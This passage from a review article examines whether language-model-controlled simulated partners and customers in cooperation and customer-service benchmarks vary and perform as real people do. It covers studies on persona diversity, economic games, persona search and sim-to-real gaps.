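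The benchmark therefore also has affective measures of how helpful, trustworthy and empathetic the agent is towards its partner. DeepSeek-V3.1, which also plays the partners and filtered their profiles, starts each segment at 5 points and deducts points for faults such as ignoring a request or giving a cold reply. An agent that sends messages in fewer than 15% of its turns can lose up to 2 more points on each measure. GPT-5.2 did better than the other untrained models on most of these measures, though its game scores were similar to DeepSeek-V3.1's.

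The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, with the simulated players. They rewarded it for finishing quickly or scoring well, for sending messages, and for behaviour that a language model judged considerate. Its efficiency improved by 19.5% and its affective scores by 24.4%. Both figures are averages of relative gains, which can look large when the starting point is low. The biggest gain, 63%, was a rise in helpfulness from 0.45 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 5.

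The test was also close to the training. All five Overcooked kitchens appeared in both. In the household game, the test tasks were new, but the agent had trained with slightly altered versions of profiles drawn from the test scenarios. (The researchers left the originals of those profiles out of the evaluation.)

Another result undermines the step count as a measure of cooperation. The researchers trained a second version of the agent with a partner that had no profile. When tested with the varied players in the household game, this version needed only 56 steps, compared with 72 and 64 for the version trained with varied players. But its affective scores were much lower, and it gradually stopped communicating and played as if it were alone. *Who is Helping Whom?* found the same problem with Overcooked scores.

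In the user study, 15 people with an average age of 22 played the household game with three versions of the small model. Both trained versions finished in significantly fewer steps than the untrained one. Participants rated the fully trained version highest for helpfulness, trust and empathy, and described the version trained without affective rewards as efficient but cold. This suggests that the training made the agent more pleasant to work with. The study did not compare the participants' play with that of any profile, so it did not test the simulated players.

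### Varying how much the person takes part

*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varies both the simulated partner's personality and how much it contributes. The benchmark has 397 tasks in customer service for shops, airlines and telephone companies, and in coding, research and bargaining. GPT-4.1 plays the human, who often knows something the agent doesn't or has to approve the agent's actions. In one task, a passenger wants the cheapest economy flight on the following day. An agent working alone keeps the original business-class cabin and fails, while one that can ask the passenger finds out which cabin they want, gets approval and books the right flight.

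The simulated person can supply missing information (clarification), comment on a plan or draft (feedback), and approve, change or block an action (control). To request one of these, the agent calls a tool and pauses. Code checks whether the test settings permit the request and, if so, passes it to the simulated person, whose prompt includes a persona with traits such as patience and assertiveness. The agent receives the answer and continues.

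Wu and colleagues define five levels of participation and test three. At the lowest level, the agent works alone. At the middle level, which they call equal partnership, the simulated person by default only answers the agent's requests. At the highest level they test, the person also volunteers a predefined piece of information at a fixed turn. A language model writes the answers, but a script sets when the person speaks up.

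With GPT-4.1 as the agent, success in the coding tasks rose from 39% alone to 52% at the middle level and 63.5% at the highest. In the research tasks, it rose from 13% to 67% and then to 70%. But the unrequested information didn't always help, a problem that can't be detected with a partner who speaks only when asked. At the highest level, GPT-4.1 solved 27 additional tasks but failed 13 that it had solved at the middle level. A language model that reviewed those 13 failures attributed seven to information that came too early and six to redundant or distracting information.

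The middle level raised the success rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points across all six areas and five agents, compared with the agents working alone. The weakest agent, Llama-3.1-8B, gained nothing, apparently because it couldn't use the help. All five agents are models from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones might need less help or use it better.

Letting the person contribute in more ways didn't always help. Wu and colleagues sorted the tasks into six kinds according to why the agent needs a person. In five of the six, allowing only the most useful type of contribution worked better than allowing all three, although some of the differences were small. When an action needed the person's permission, agents avoided unauthorised actions in every task if control was the only type allowed, but in only about half of the tasks if they could ask only for clarification or only for feedback.

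To study personality separately, Wu and colleagues kept the level of participation fixed and gave GPT-4.1 three personas in each area. The coding personas, for example, are a novice who offers few comments, a senior reviewer who gives detailed ones, and an impatient programmer who cares about speed. The gap in success rate between the best and worst persona was 22 points in coding, 33 in research and 63 in bargaining, but less than 7 in each of the customer service areas. The bargaining gap is not very surprising, because one of the personas is a hostile negotiator. The share of steps taken by the simulated person hardly changed between personas, which suggests that the content of the person's contributions mattered more than the amount.

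The model that plays the person also affects the results. Wu and colleagues repeated 60 tasks with four different models in this role. GPT-4.1 solved 15% of the tasks alone, 27% when GPT-4.1 also played the person, and 40% when DeepSeek-V3 did. With the other two models, it solved between 27% and 40%.

In the same experiment, the GPT-4.1 agent beat the Claude Sonnet 4 agent by 5 points when GPT-4.1 simulated the person, and by 18 points when Claude Sonnet 4 did. Changing the simulator left the ranking the same but more than tripled the gap. With only 60 tasks, chance could explain part of that increase.

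People checked a sample of 79 scenarios from the benchmark for realism and usability, and approved 91% of them. This check did not cover whether the simulated person behaves like a real one, which Wu and colleagues treat as a separate question.

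## Whether LLM-controlled partners vary as people do

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a large amount of text, written by people who disagree about many things, including how to work together. To predict how a bossy person's message will continue, it has to learn something about how bossy people talk and act, and likewise for people who are shy, careless or easily bored. A short profile might then be enough to make the model behave like the person described, without anyone writing rules for that behavior.

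Designers rarely use the model in that state, though. After this first stage, called pretraining, developers train the model further on example answers and on judgements of its own answers, until it behaves like a helpful assistant. This post-training favours a patient, clear and cooperative manner, which may persist even when the profile describes a different character. The same model also usually plays every partner, so a loner and a leader can make the same mistakes, such as choosing distant objects over identical nearby ones, as Du and colleagues' helpers tended to do.

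### How much post-training narrows a model

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much diversity was lost in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published a copy from each stage of training. Each copy answered every prompt 16 times, in 15 tasks ranging from arithmetic to story writing, and an embedding model measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The two fully post-trained versions kept 34% and 38% of the pretrained model's diversity. By another measure, the 16 answers contained the equivalent of about 3.4 distinct answers before post-training and 1.8 after.

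In story writing, one version's wording became much more varied while the content of its stories became more alike. Simulated partners could likewise send messages that sound like different people while acting in nearly the same way. This is also a reason to be wary of diversity measures that include the model's written reasoning, as *CollabBench*'s seem to.

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers in one set of programming tasks, just 38% of the loss remained. Fewer wrong answers are good for an assistant, but a simulated person needs to make some of the mistakes that people make. Turning off the model's step-by-step reasoning did not restore the variety. Versions trained by reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model kept 93% of the variety on average, so the loss seems to depend on how developers post-train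 the model.

Stronger models won't necessarily be more varied. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares pretrained models with their post-trained versions on stories that begin "Once upon a time". It reports that the post-trained versions wrote less varied stories under every way of prompting, including a request for several different stories at once, and that larger post-trained models were mostly less varied than smaller ones.

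### Many profiles, few kinds of people

Those experiments repeated the same prompt, whereas a benchmark gives each partner its own profile. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, tested whether profiles solve the problem. They wrote 1,144 profiles, each with 26 attributes such as age, political views and hobbies, and had eight models answer a 44-question personality test as each person. They compared the models' answers with those of 2,058 real people.

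The simulated people clustered together. Coverage, the share of real people whose answers were close to a simulated person's, ranged from 6% to 80% depending on the model. Even the model with 80% coverage varied in only about half as many independent ways as people did. The model with 6% coverage gave very varied answers, but most of them were unlike any real person's. Increasing the number of profiles from 50 to 1,100 helped little, and extra training for role-play reduced coverage in both model families where Xiao and colleagues could compare versions.

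The models that followed their profiles most faithfully also exaggerated them. Each profile set traits such as extraversion to low, neutral or high. In the most faithful models, the gap between the "high" and "low" groups was 8 to 14 times the typical spread within a group. Xiao and colleagues call a gap of 2 huge by the standards of personality research, but that standard comes from comparing groups that weren't sorted by the trait, such as men and women. If a trait follows a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds of real people differ by about 4 times the spread within each third. The models' gaps are still two to three times too large, but the exaggeration is smaller than the comparison with 2 suggests.

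This may be a problem for *CollabBench*, which keeps the profiles that its models follow most consistently. But a questionnaire can't show how the same models would behave in a kitchen. One model chose the middle option for 84% of the personality questions but used a wider range of answers than any other model on a set of moral dilemmas. Designers therefore have to measure variety in the task they care about.

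### What counts as matching people

Simulated partners can match people's average behaviour, match the whole distribution of behaviour, or cover everything that people do. Suppose that half of people do 80% of the work when they have a helper and the other half do 20%. Simulated partners who all do 50% have the right average, but a helper that suits them by always doing half the work would suit none of the people.

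Let h(b) be the share of people who behave in way b, and let s(b) be the share of simulated partners that do.

| Standard | Requirement | Simulated partners that meet it in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Average | The mean of b is the same under s and h | All do 50% of the work |
| Distribution | s(b) = h(b) for every b | Half do 80%, half do 20% |
| Coverage | s(b) > 0 wherever h(b) > 0 | Nine do 80%, one does 20% |

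If a benchmark reports one score as an estimate of results with people, it needs the right distribution of partners, because the score is an average over them. Matching average behaviour isn't enough, as the example shows. A benchmark meant to find failures needs coverage, since a helper may fail only with unusual people. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persona Generators* that developers should prioritise coverage when stress-testing an AI product, because rare users cause many of the worst failures but barely affect a population's statistics.

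Coverage also makes the right distribution easier to reach. A designer who scores each way of behaving separately can apply the weights h(b) after the tests, but weighting cannot make up for a behaviour that was never tested. Drawing partners at random, even from a perfect distribution, is less reliable because the samples are small. If one person in 50 has a certain habit, a random set of 15 partners, the number *CollabBench* uses for each layout, has a 74% chance of lacking it. Designers should therefore choose partners for coverage and use data from people to weight the results.

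### No free riders among 540 agents

The evidence on cooperation itself comes mostly from economic games, in which players can gain at one another's expense. *Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) put 540 simulated players into groups of four that drew materials from a shared store over eight rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro each controlled 180 players. Afterwards, each player stated how much material it would take in response to each of ten amounts the others might take. Economists use the same kind of question to sort people into types.

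In the basic version of the game, 92% of the Claude players, 100% of the Llama players and 95% of the Nova players belonged to the same cooperative type, which takes less when others take more. In a 2001 experiment by Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, about half of the people were conditional cooperators and 30% were free riders, who contribute nothing whatever the others do. None of the simulated players was a free rider in any version of the game.

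That comparison is rough. People in the 2001 experiment contributed to a shared pot instead of drawing from a store, and free riding was the most profitable choice. In the simulated game, every player received whatever it asked for and nobody's taking affected anyone else's result, so players gained nothing by free riding. Downes and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also gave all the players in each version of the game the same prompt, so the result describes how the models behave by default. A profile describing a selfish person might well produce a selfish player.

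Still, the default does look strong. In another version, players paid running costs each round and dropped out if their reserves reached zero. Depending on the model, 22% to 32% of players went bankrupt, although they could have survived by asking for more. The rules of the game can also affect how much a model's players vary. Nova's players were more varied in this version, with only 51% still belonging to the main cooperative type, 27% matching what others took, and the rest fitting no type.

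Downes and colleagues think the models lack variety because they learned to predict text and have never had anything at stake. They consider the most plausible alternative explanation to be that the models have a narrow range of default behaviour, and suggest testing this by repeating the game with varied profiles. Post-training may not be the whole cause. They cite work by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos in which the pretrained Llama-3-8B leaned towards cooperation even more than the post-trained version. This result covers only one pair of models and one game, but it suggests that using pretrained models wouldn't necessarily produce free riders.

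In a household or kitchen test, the equivalent of a free rider is a partner who lets the helper do everything. A benchmark that relies on the model's default behaviour would probably not include such a partner.

### The right average with too little spread

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) used LLM agents to repeat a large experiment in which people played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. In each round, a player either cooperates or defects with all of its neighbours. Two cooperators earn 7 points each. A defector earns 10 from a cooperator, who gets nothing, and two defectors also get nothing. The researchers called the choices "green" and "brown" to make the game harder for the models to recognise.

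They tried nine open models, which cooperated at very different rates, and continued with a version of Llama 4 because it came closest to the human average. The averages therefore match partly because of this selection. Cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, as it did with people. The table shows how often players cooperated and how much individuals differed, measured by the standard deviation in percentage points.

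| Network | People: average | People: spread | Llama 4: average | Llama 4: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, same neighbours | 37% | 17 | 29% | 7 |
| Grid, new neighbours each round | 29% | 21 | 24% | 5 |
| Uneven network, same neighbours | 41% | 16 | 31% | 15 |
| Uneven network, new neighbours each round | 32% | 21 | 36% | 9 |

The simulated players were much more alike than people in three of the four networks. The exception was a network where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Some of the spread there may come from differences in the players' situations rather than in their character. In the grid, where every player was in much the same position, the spread was less than half as large as among people.

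Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also calculated the results for a population of identical players who each cooperate at random, at the average human rate. In two of the networks, these random players came closer to the human distribution than Llama 4 did. They had an advantage because their average was set to match the human one, but a model that had captured real differences between people should still have come closer than they did.

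The usual ways of adding variety helped little. When the researchers varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, the distribution stayed about as narrow. Describing some players as students or giving them a gender made no clear difference, although these labels are far less detailed than *CollabBench*'s profiles. Replacing a fifth of the players with random ones brought the distribution closer to the human one in most of the networks, but this adds noise rather than differences a helper could learn about.

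The players also reacted to others differently from people. People's willingness to cooperate depends on whether they cooperated in the previous round and how many of their neighbours did. In the grid, Llama 4 players who had just defected responded to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite direction from people. A helper tested with such partners could learn to expect generosity to have an effect that it would not have on people.

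### Fixed and changing partners

People tend to cooperate more when they expect to meet a partner again. In an experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues, people cooperated in 56% of rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma when they kept the same partner and in 28.5% when partners changed. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) tested five small open models and did not find this effect. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round in both conditions. When partners changed, Gemma's rate fell from 93% to 88%, the largest drop of any model, while Phi's rose from 28% to 50%.

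This was a small student project without statistical tests, and the models it used are far weaker than current ones. Its two conditions also differed from those in the human experiment. In the version with changing partners, the prompt only told the model that its partner would change, and the other player was a model without memory. The researchers required the models to answer with a single letter, which may have prevented them from thinking about the situation at all.

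*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for that last explanation. It tested Llama-3.1-8B, which Gao and Raffo also used. The model cooperated almost at random when it had to answer in one word, but its choices became much more like people's when it could reason first. A better prompt or a stronger model might therefore produce a reaction to changing partners, and the test would be easy to repeat.

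### The case that models can stand in for people

Cera Palatsi and colleagues provide the best evidence on the other side. They used data from more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona, who had played single rounds of 121 games. Players chose whether to cooperate in each game, and the rewards varied so that cooperation was sometimes clearly the best choice and sometimes a risk. The researchers ran each game 20 times with three open models and compared the models' cooperation rates with people's.

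Across the 121 games, Llama's rates had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, compared with 0.78 for the predictions of standard game theory, which assumes perfectly rational players. Llama was given no profiles, so a model can evidently capture how an average person responds to incentives without them, including some of the ways people depart from perfect rationality.

However, the result depended on the choice of model and a lot of adjustment. The correlations for Mistral and Qwen were only 0.70 and 0.79. The researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to correct mistakes, and used a second model to discard answers with faulty logic. They also published the model's predictions for 320 new games in advance, which will allow a fairer test once people have played those games.

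The comparison also covers only averages. The original experiment sorted the festival visitors into types. About 30% were "envious" and mainly wanted to do better than the other player, 17% nearly always cooperated, and others chose according to the best or worst possible outcome. If one type cooperates where another doesn't, a model that cooperates in ten runs out of 20 could match their average without reproducing either type.

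*LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (Justus and Baber, 2025) tested language models as stand-ins for people in a setting closer to a cooperation benchmark. Two hunters move on a small grid and can catch a hare alone for 1 point or a stag together for 5. The researchers compared the models' choices in 15 positions with those of 30 ordinary participants and of expert judges. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with the experts was 0.60 for the larger Llama model and 0.58 for Mixtral, but only 0.07 for the participants.

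The models made sensible choices, as the experts did, but most people chose differently, so a helper tested with these models would have unusually good partners. The researchers could make the models more cautious or more daring by adding a sentence such as "You are risk averse." This sentence was the main source of variety because they set the temperature to zero, which makes a model give the same answer every time.

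In another experiment, ten people and the models moved a hunter around the grid alongside a scripted hunter. The models' paths looked similar to people's, but Justus and Baber compared them only by eye and for a few scenarios. They did not measure whether the models' paths varied as much as people's.

These experiments show that a model can match people's average choices and that a prompt can shift its behaviour in a chosen direction. None of them shows a set of simulated partners whose behaviour has the same distribution as people's. But they don't rule this out, because none of the experiments with games used detailed and varied profiles.

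### Searching for profiles that produce different behaviour

Varied profiles may not produce varied behaviour, so a designer can choose profiles by what the partners do. *Algorithmic Prompt Generation for Diverse Human-like Teaming and Communication* (Srikanth, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) automates this with PLAN-QD, which uses quality-diversity search. This kind of search looks for many good solutions that differ from one another instead of a single best one.

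They tested it in Steakhouse, a more complex relative of Overcooked in which two players grill meat, chop onions, wash plates and serve dishes. The designer first chooses some measures of behaviour. Here they were the differences between the two players in how much meat they grilled, how many onions they chopped and how many dishes they served. These measures form the axes of a grid, called the archive, and each cell has room for one pair of profiles. The search works as follows:

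1. Pick a random pair of profiles from the archive, or a standard pair at the start.
2. Pick a random direction, such as more onions for one player, and have a language model rewrite the profiles to push behaviour that way.
3. Let two players with the new profiles play four games, and take the median of their scores and of each measure.
4. Use the measures to find the matching cell. Store the new pair there if the cell is empty or if the pair scored higher than the one already in it.
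5. Repeat until 100 pairs have played.

If x is a pair of profiles, J(x) its score and m(x) its measured behaviour, the search is looking for the best pair in every cell z:

$$x_z^* = \arg\max_{x\,:\,m(x)\in z} J(x)$$

A profile that describes a player as loving onions but doesn't change the player's behavior ends up in the same cell as before, and adds nothing unless it scores higher. The archive also lets the search advance in small steps. Turning an ordinary cook into one who only grills may take several rewrites, and each intermediate version is a starting point for the next.

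For comparison, the researchers had a language model write 100 pairs of profiles from the same starting pair, without the measures or the archive. In an open kitchen without communication, PLAN-QD filled an average of 35% of the cells in grids that combine two measures at a time, compared with 30% for this simpler method. In a kitchen where the players depend on each other for ingredients, the averages were 13% and 6%. PLAN-QD also did better on measures it had not been told to vary, with 33% against 24% in the open kitchen, which is stronger evidence that the search produces broadly different behaviour.

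### How closely the searched partners resemble people

Srikanth and colleagues also recruited 54 people, who played in pairs, some with a voice call and some with no way to talk. The table shows the percentage by which communication changed four measures in each kitchen, with results for people before the slash and for PLAN-QD's players after it.

| Measure | Open | Ring | Hallway | Forced coordination |
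|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −3 / −5 | −4 / −7 | +1 / +2 | +25 / +37 |
| Delay between actions | +5 / +1 | +7 / −4 | −7 / +4 | −21 / −2 |
| Share of work by the less active player | −4 / −2 | +8 / +9 | +8 / +1 | +20 / +8 |
| Specialisation | +4 / +2 | −7 / +4 | −2 / +1 | +9 / +9 |

The models and people changed in the same direction in 12 of the 16 comparisons. If each comparison had an even chance of matching, 12 or more matches would occur 3.8% of the time. That calculation assumes the comparisons are independent, but the same people produced all of them. Communication also had no statistically significant effect on people's scores in any single kitchen, so some of the human trends that the models matched may be due to chance. The size of the change often differed a lot between the models and people, as it did for the delay between actions in the last kitchen.

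These comparisons use averages, so they don't show whether the players varied as people do. The evidence on that is visual. In maps of the archive, PLAN-QD reached some extremes that also appeared among people but that the simpler method missed. These included players who did very little, like participants who hadn't fully understood the rules.

PLAN-QD also found behaviour that no human pair showed, which Srikanth and colleagues present as an advantage. Their example is a large negative difference in how much meat the two players picked up. But a large positive difference did occur among people, and in an open kitchen that is the same division of labour with the player labels swapped. Truly new behaviour would be harder to interpret because, with fewer than 30 human pairs, it could be either rare behaviour that a larger study would have found or something that people never do.

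Srikanth and colleagues' later summary of the work, *Improving Human-Robot Interaction via a Population of Synthetic Human-like Teams*, describes the match with people as partial and suggests using the players as a test suite for robots. That use would require some changes, because the search measures pairs of language models, and a player who grills everything beside one teammate may behave differently beside a robot. Each cell also keeps only the highest-scoring pair, so clumsy players remain only where no higher-scoring pair behaves the same way. A designer who wants clumsy partners would have to make clumsiness one of the behaviors the search measures.

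Like hand-written lists of events, the search can only vary partners along dimensions that somebody thought of. *LLM-Assisted Semantically Diverse Teammate Generation for Efficient Multi-agent Coordination* hands part of that job to a language model, which proposes new ways of working together. Reinforcement learning trains a partner to carry out each one, and the program then checks that the result is new and fits the description. The range of behaviour then depends on how varied the language model's proposals are, and post-training may have narrowed them.

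Paglieri and colleagues apply a similar search to the program that writes the profiles. One part of the program decides where each simulated person stands on the chosen axes, and another fills in the details of their life. Over 500 rounds, a language model rewrote the program's code, and the search kept the versions whose profiles led to the most varied questionnaire answers. On ten new questionnaires, the best versions did better on all six measures of diversity than profiles based on US population statistics. Such a program, once found, can write profiles for a new setting with little computation. But nobody knows whether simulated people who answer a questionnaire differently would also behave differently when working with a robot.

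Weighting the results also requires knowing how common each kind of behaviour is among people. A study with 54 participants can roughly estimate this for common habits, but a habit that one person in 50 has would turn up in only about one participant.

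## Whether results with LLM-controlled partners hold with real people

Even if LLM-controlled partners vary less than people do, agents might still get similar scores with both, or at least rank in the same order.

### Household tasks with a model, then with people

In 2024, Chang and colleagues tested whether results with an LLM-controlled partner hold with real people, using PARTNR, their benchmark of household tasks. A robot and a person share an instruction, such as moving all the dirty plates to the sink, and only the person can do certain steps, such as washing a dish or filling a kettle. In the automated runs, the language model Llama 3.1-70B controlled a simulated person. In the human study, 129 people either played that role with a mouse and keyboard or worked on the tasks in other combinations.

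Two of the robots worked with both kinds of partner. The first used Llama 3.1-70B, the same model as the simulated person. The second used a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, trained on the large model's successful runs. The table covers two sets of 1,000 tasks, and the second set was harder.

| Task set and team | Success with simulated person | Success with real person | Steps with simulated person | Steps with real person |
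|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, person alone | 73% | 93% | 2,519 | 3,047 |
| First set, with large-model robot | 73% | 91% | 3,295 | 4,268 |
| First set, with small-model robot | 70% | 92% | 3,229 | 3,443 |
| Second set, person alone | 68% | 89% | 2,632 | 3,938 |
| Second set, with large-model robot | 63% | 87% | 3,353 | 4,080 |
| Second set, with small-model robot | 51% | 87% | 3,461 | 3,403 |

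Both robots succeeded far more often with real people than with the simulated person. Chang and colleagues explain that people adapt to a robot's mistakes, while the simulated person "is unable to recover from partner mistakes". The second set supports this, since adding the small-model robot lowered the simulated person's success rate by 17 points but real people's by only 2. In the first set, however, the simulated person failed just as often alone as with the large-model robot, so much of the gap there may come from the simulated person's own planning errors.

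The gap in success is also somewhat inflated. People could attempt each task up to three times, with an explanation of what had gone wrong, and the researchers kept the best attempt. They describe no such retries for the simulated person. If attempts were independent, a 55% success rate per attempt would produce 91% over three. Attempts at the same task aren't independent, so the first-attempt rate was probably higher than 55%, but it is unclear by how much. The researchers had also removed tasks that people couldn't complete in six tries.

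Measured by step counts, the simulation correctly predicted that the large-model robot would slow its partner down in both sets, and that the small-model robot would do so in the first. In the second set, it predicted that a person with the small-model robot would need 31% more steps than a person alone, but real people with that robot needed 14% fewer.

The simulation also favoured the wrong robot in the second set. With the simulated person, the large-model robot's success rate was 12 points higher. With real people, the two robots succeeded equally often, and teams with the small-model robot took 17% fewer steps. Chang and colleagues attribute this to planning speed. In the automated runs, the small model took about half a second to plan each action, and the large one took about 4.6 seconds. The simulated person presumably waited while the robot planned, since the two robots' step counts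 were so similar in those runs, whereas a real person keeps working.

This would also explain why the large-model robot did 60% of the sub-tasks with the simulated person but only 16% with real people in the first set. The small-model robot did 26% with real people. The robot did 59% when a second person controlled it, so its body does not explain the lower shares.

A current model would plan better than Llama 3.1 in either role, but using one wouldn't fix the problem that simulated time stops while the robot plans.

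### An index with six parts

The two largest studies of this question both use τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. A language model plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return a purchase, and the agent looks up records and makes the changes. A program then checks whether the database is in the expected state. Because the customer and agent only exchange typed messages, these studies show how well models imitate the way people talk. They don't test physical coordination, such as whether a simulated cook gets in the way.

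In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, so the researchers could compare people with other people as well as with 31 simulators.

To summarise the comparison, they created the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. Four of its six parts compare behaviour: how customers communicate (D1), how much information they give and when (D2), how they clarify things (D3), and how they react when something goes wrong (D4). Each part averages several measures, such as the percentage of messages that are polite. If M is the simulator's value on a measure and H is the human value, the score is

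$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

For example, 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48. Only 1% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's, which gives a score of 7.

The fifth part compares the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers, using a calibration error (ECE). The sixth compares how the simulator and people rate the same conversations in a survey, using the average difference between their ratings (MAE). The index is the plain average of all six:

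$$\text{USI} = \frac{D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100(1 - \text{ECE}) + 100(1 - \text{MAE})}{6}$$

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The human figures come from comparing the groups of people with each other.

| Part | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
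| Success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Survey ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Communication style accounts for 7 of the 17 points separating DeepSeek-V3.1 from people, and success rates account for less than one. The difference in communication style matters to developers training an agent to understand terse customers. But the difference in success rates is more important for a benchmark that reports only how often an agent succeeds, and it is much more encouraging.

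The index can therefore be a misleading guide to score fidelity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 0.081, the same as between groups of people, but ranked 28th of the 31 simulators with an index of 60.3. GPT-3.5-turbo had a higher index, 62.1, despite having by far the largest calibration error, 0.339. Zhou, Sun and colleagues warn that the index is no substitute for its components, which they report separately.

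### Easier customers

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when people played the customers. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models in that role, and the highest rate with any simulator was 77.8%. A company relying on that simulator would expect about 22 failures per 100 tasks instead of the roughly 36 that occurred with people.

The simulated customers made the agent's job easier than real people did, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues call an "easy mode" for agents. In one task, a customer returns an air purifier. The real person typed only a name and a postcode, got an authentication error, and later wasn't sure which order it was. That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the customer, gave the same details in full sentences, confirmed exactly what it wanted, and finished in three turns.

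The simulators also rated the agent too favorably. GPT-5.1, which the researchers examined in detail, gave it much higher ratings than people did for human-likeness and higher ratings for willingness to use it again. Its ratings for task completion were slightly lower than people's.

Better simulators would not solve every problem with the scores, because people often disagreed with the automatic check. They judged the agent successful in 71% of the conversations that the check counted as failures. In a third of those it counted as successes, they said the agent had failed or only partly succeeded. The 63.6% and 77.8% figures are based on database results, so the difference between them may not match the difference in customer satisfaction.

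More capable models were not reliably better simulators. In the GPT family, the index tended to rise with general ability. But Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0 while Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or people scored between 46.9 and 67.2. The agent also succeeded less often with these four than with people, which the researchers attribute to the models' trouble following the role-play instructions rather than to greater realism.

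Asking GPT-5-mini to behave more like a human didn't work either. On 50 tasks, the researchers told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors. The figures below are percentages, mostly of messages. Front-loading is the share of a customer's words in the first two messages.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | Human-like prompt |
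|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11 | 44 | 28 |
| Front-loading | 32 | 43 | 38 |
| Uncertainty | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Emotion | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Changes of plan | 12 | 8 | 6 |

The customers became less polite and held back more information, as intended, but they expressed too much uncertainty and used less emotional language than before. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Almost two thirds of that drop came from the reactions to errors, which the researchers measure by counting words and phrases anywhere in a conversation. Some of these are so rare that a few angry messages can change the score noticeably. The rise in calibration error, from 0.18 to 0.29, is harder to dismiss. The experiment tested only one model and one prompt, so a better prompt might still succeed.

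### Calibration error on a small example

Zhou, Sun and colleagues adapted their calibration error from *Lost in Simulation*, the earlier τ-bench study. That study tested GPT-4o as the agent on 18 retail tasks, with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. To choose the tasks, its researchers ran the benchmark five times with a simulated customer, then picked three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from zero to five successes in five runs.

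Let wᵢ be the share of human conversations at difficulty level i. The calibration error is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i w_i\,\bigl|\,s_i^{\text{people}} - s_i^{\text{sim}}\,\bigr|$$

where the two s terms are the agent's success rates with people and with simulated customers. Two of the levels show how it works. On the tasks where the agent never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of US participants, an error of 30.8 points. On the tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with 39.0% of US participants, an error of 21 points. If the two levels have equal weight, the calibration error is 25.9 points.

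Comparing averages would have hidden most of this. Over the same two levels, the agent averaged 30% with simulated customers and 34.9% with people, because the errors go in opposite directions and nearly cancel. Across all six levels, the calibration error for US participants was 15.1 points, although the overall success rates (50% and 45.2%) were only about 5 points apart.

Some of the error is probably due to chance, because the researchers used the same five runs to sort the tasks and to measure the simulated success rates. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time on a task will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time. If the researchers pick tasks because the agent failed five times, some of those tasks will look harder than they are, and the agent will do better on them in later runs, even with the same simulated customer. Repeating the simulated runs after choosing the tasks would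 remove this bias.

### Whose results the simulation predicts

*Lost in Simulation* compared White Americans who mostly speak Standard American English with Black Americans who mostly speak African American Vernacular English. All the groups had the same tasks and the same simulated results, so chance in the sorting can't easily explain the differences between them.

| Group | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
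|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |

The agent did worse with the second group even after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty (p < 0.001). The simulated customers' overall success rate of 50% happened to match the first group's almost exactly, but it was more than 10 points higher than the second group's. A test with only simulated customers would therefore not have shown how much worse the agent did with the second group. Among people aged 55 and over, the difference between the groups was nearly 19 points, but that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English.

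Among participants aged 18 to 34, the calibration error was 18.9 for India, 17.6 for Nigeria and 15.6 for Kenya, compared with 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customers names and cities from each country reduced the error by 7.9 points for India, raised it by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed it for Nigeria. Telling the simulated customers to be less polite reduced the error for some groups and raised it for others.

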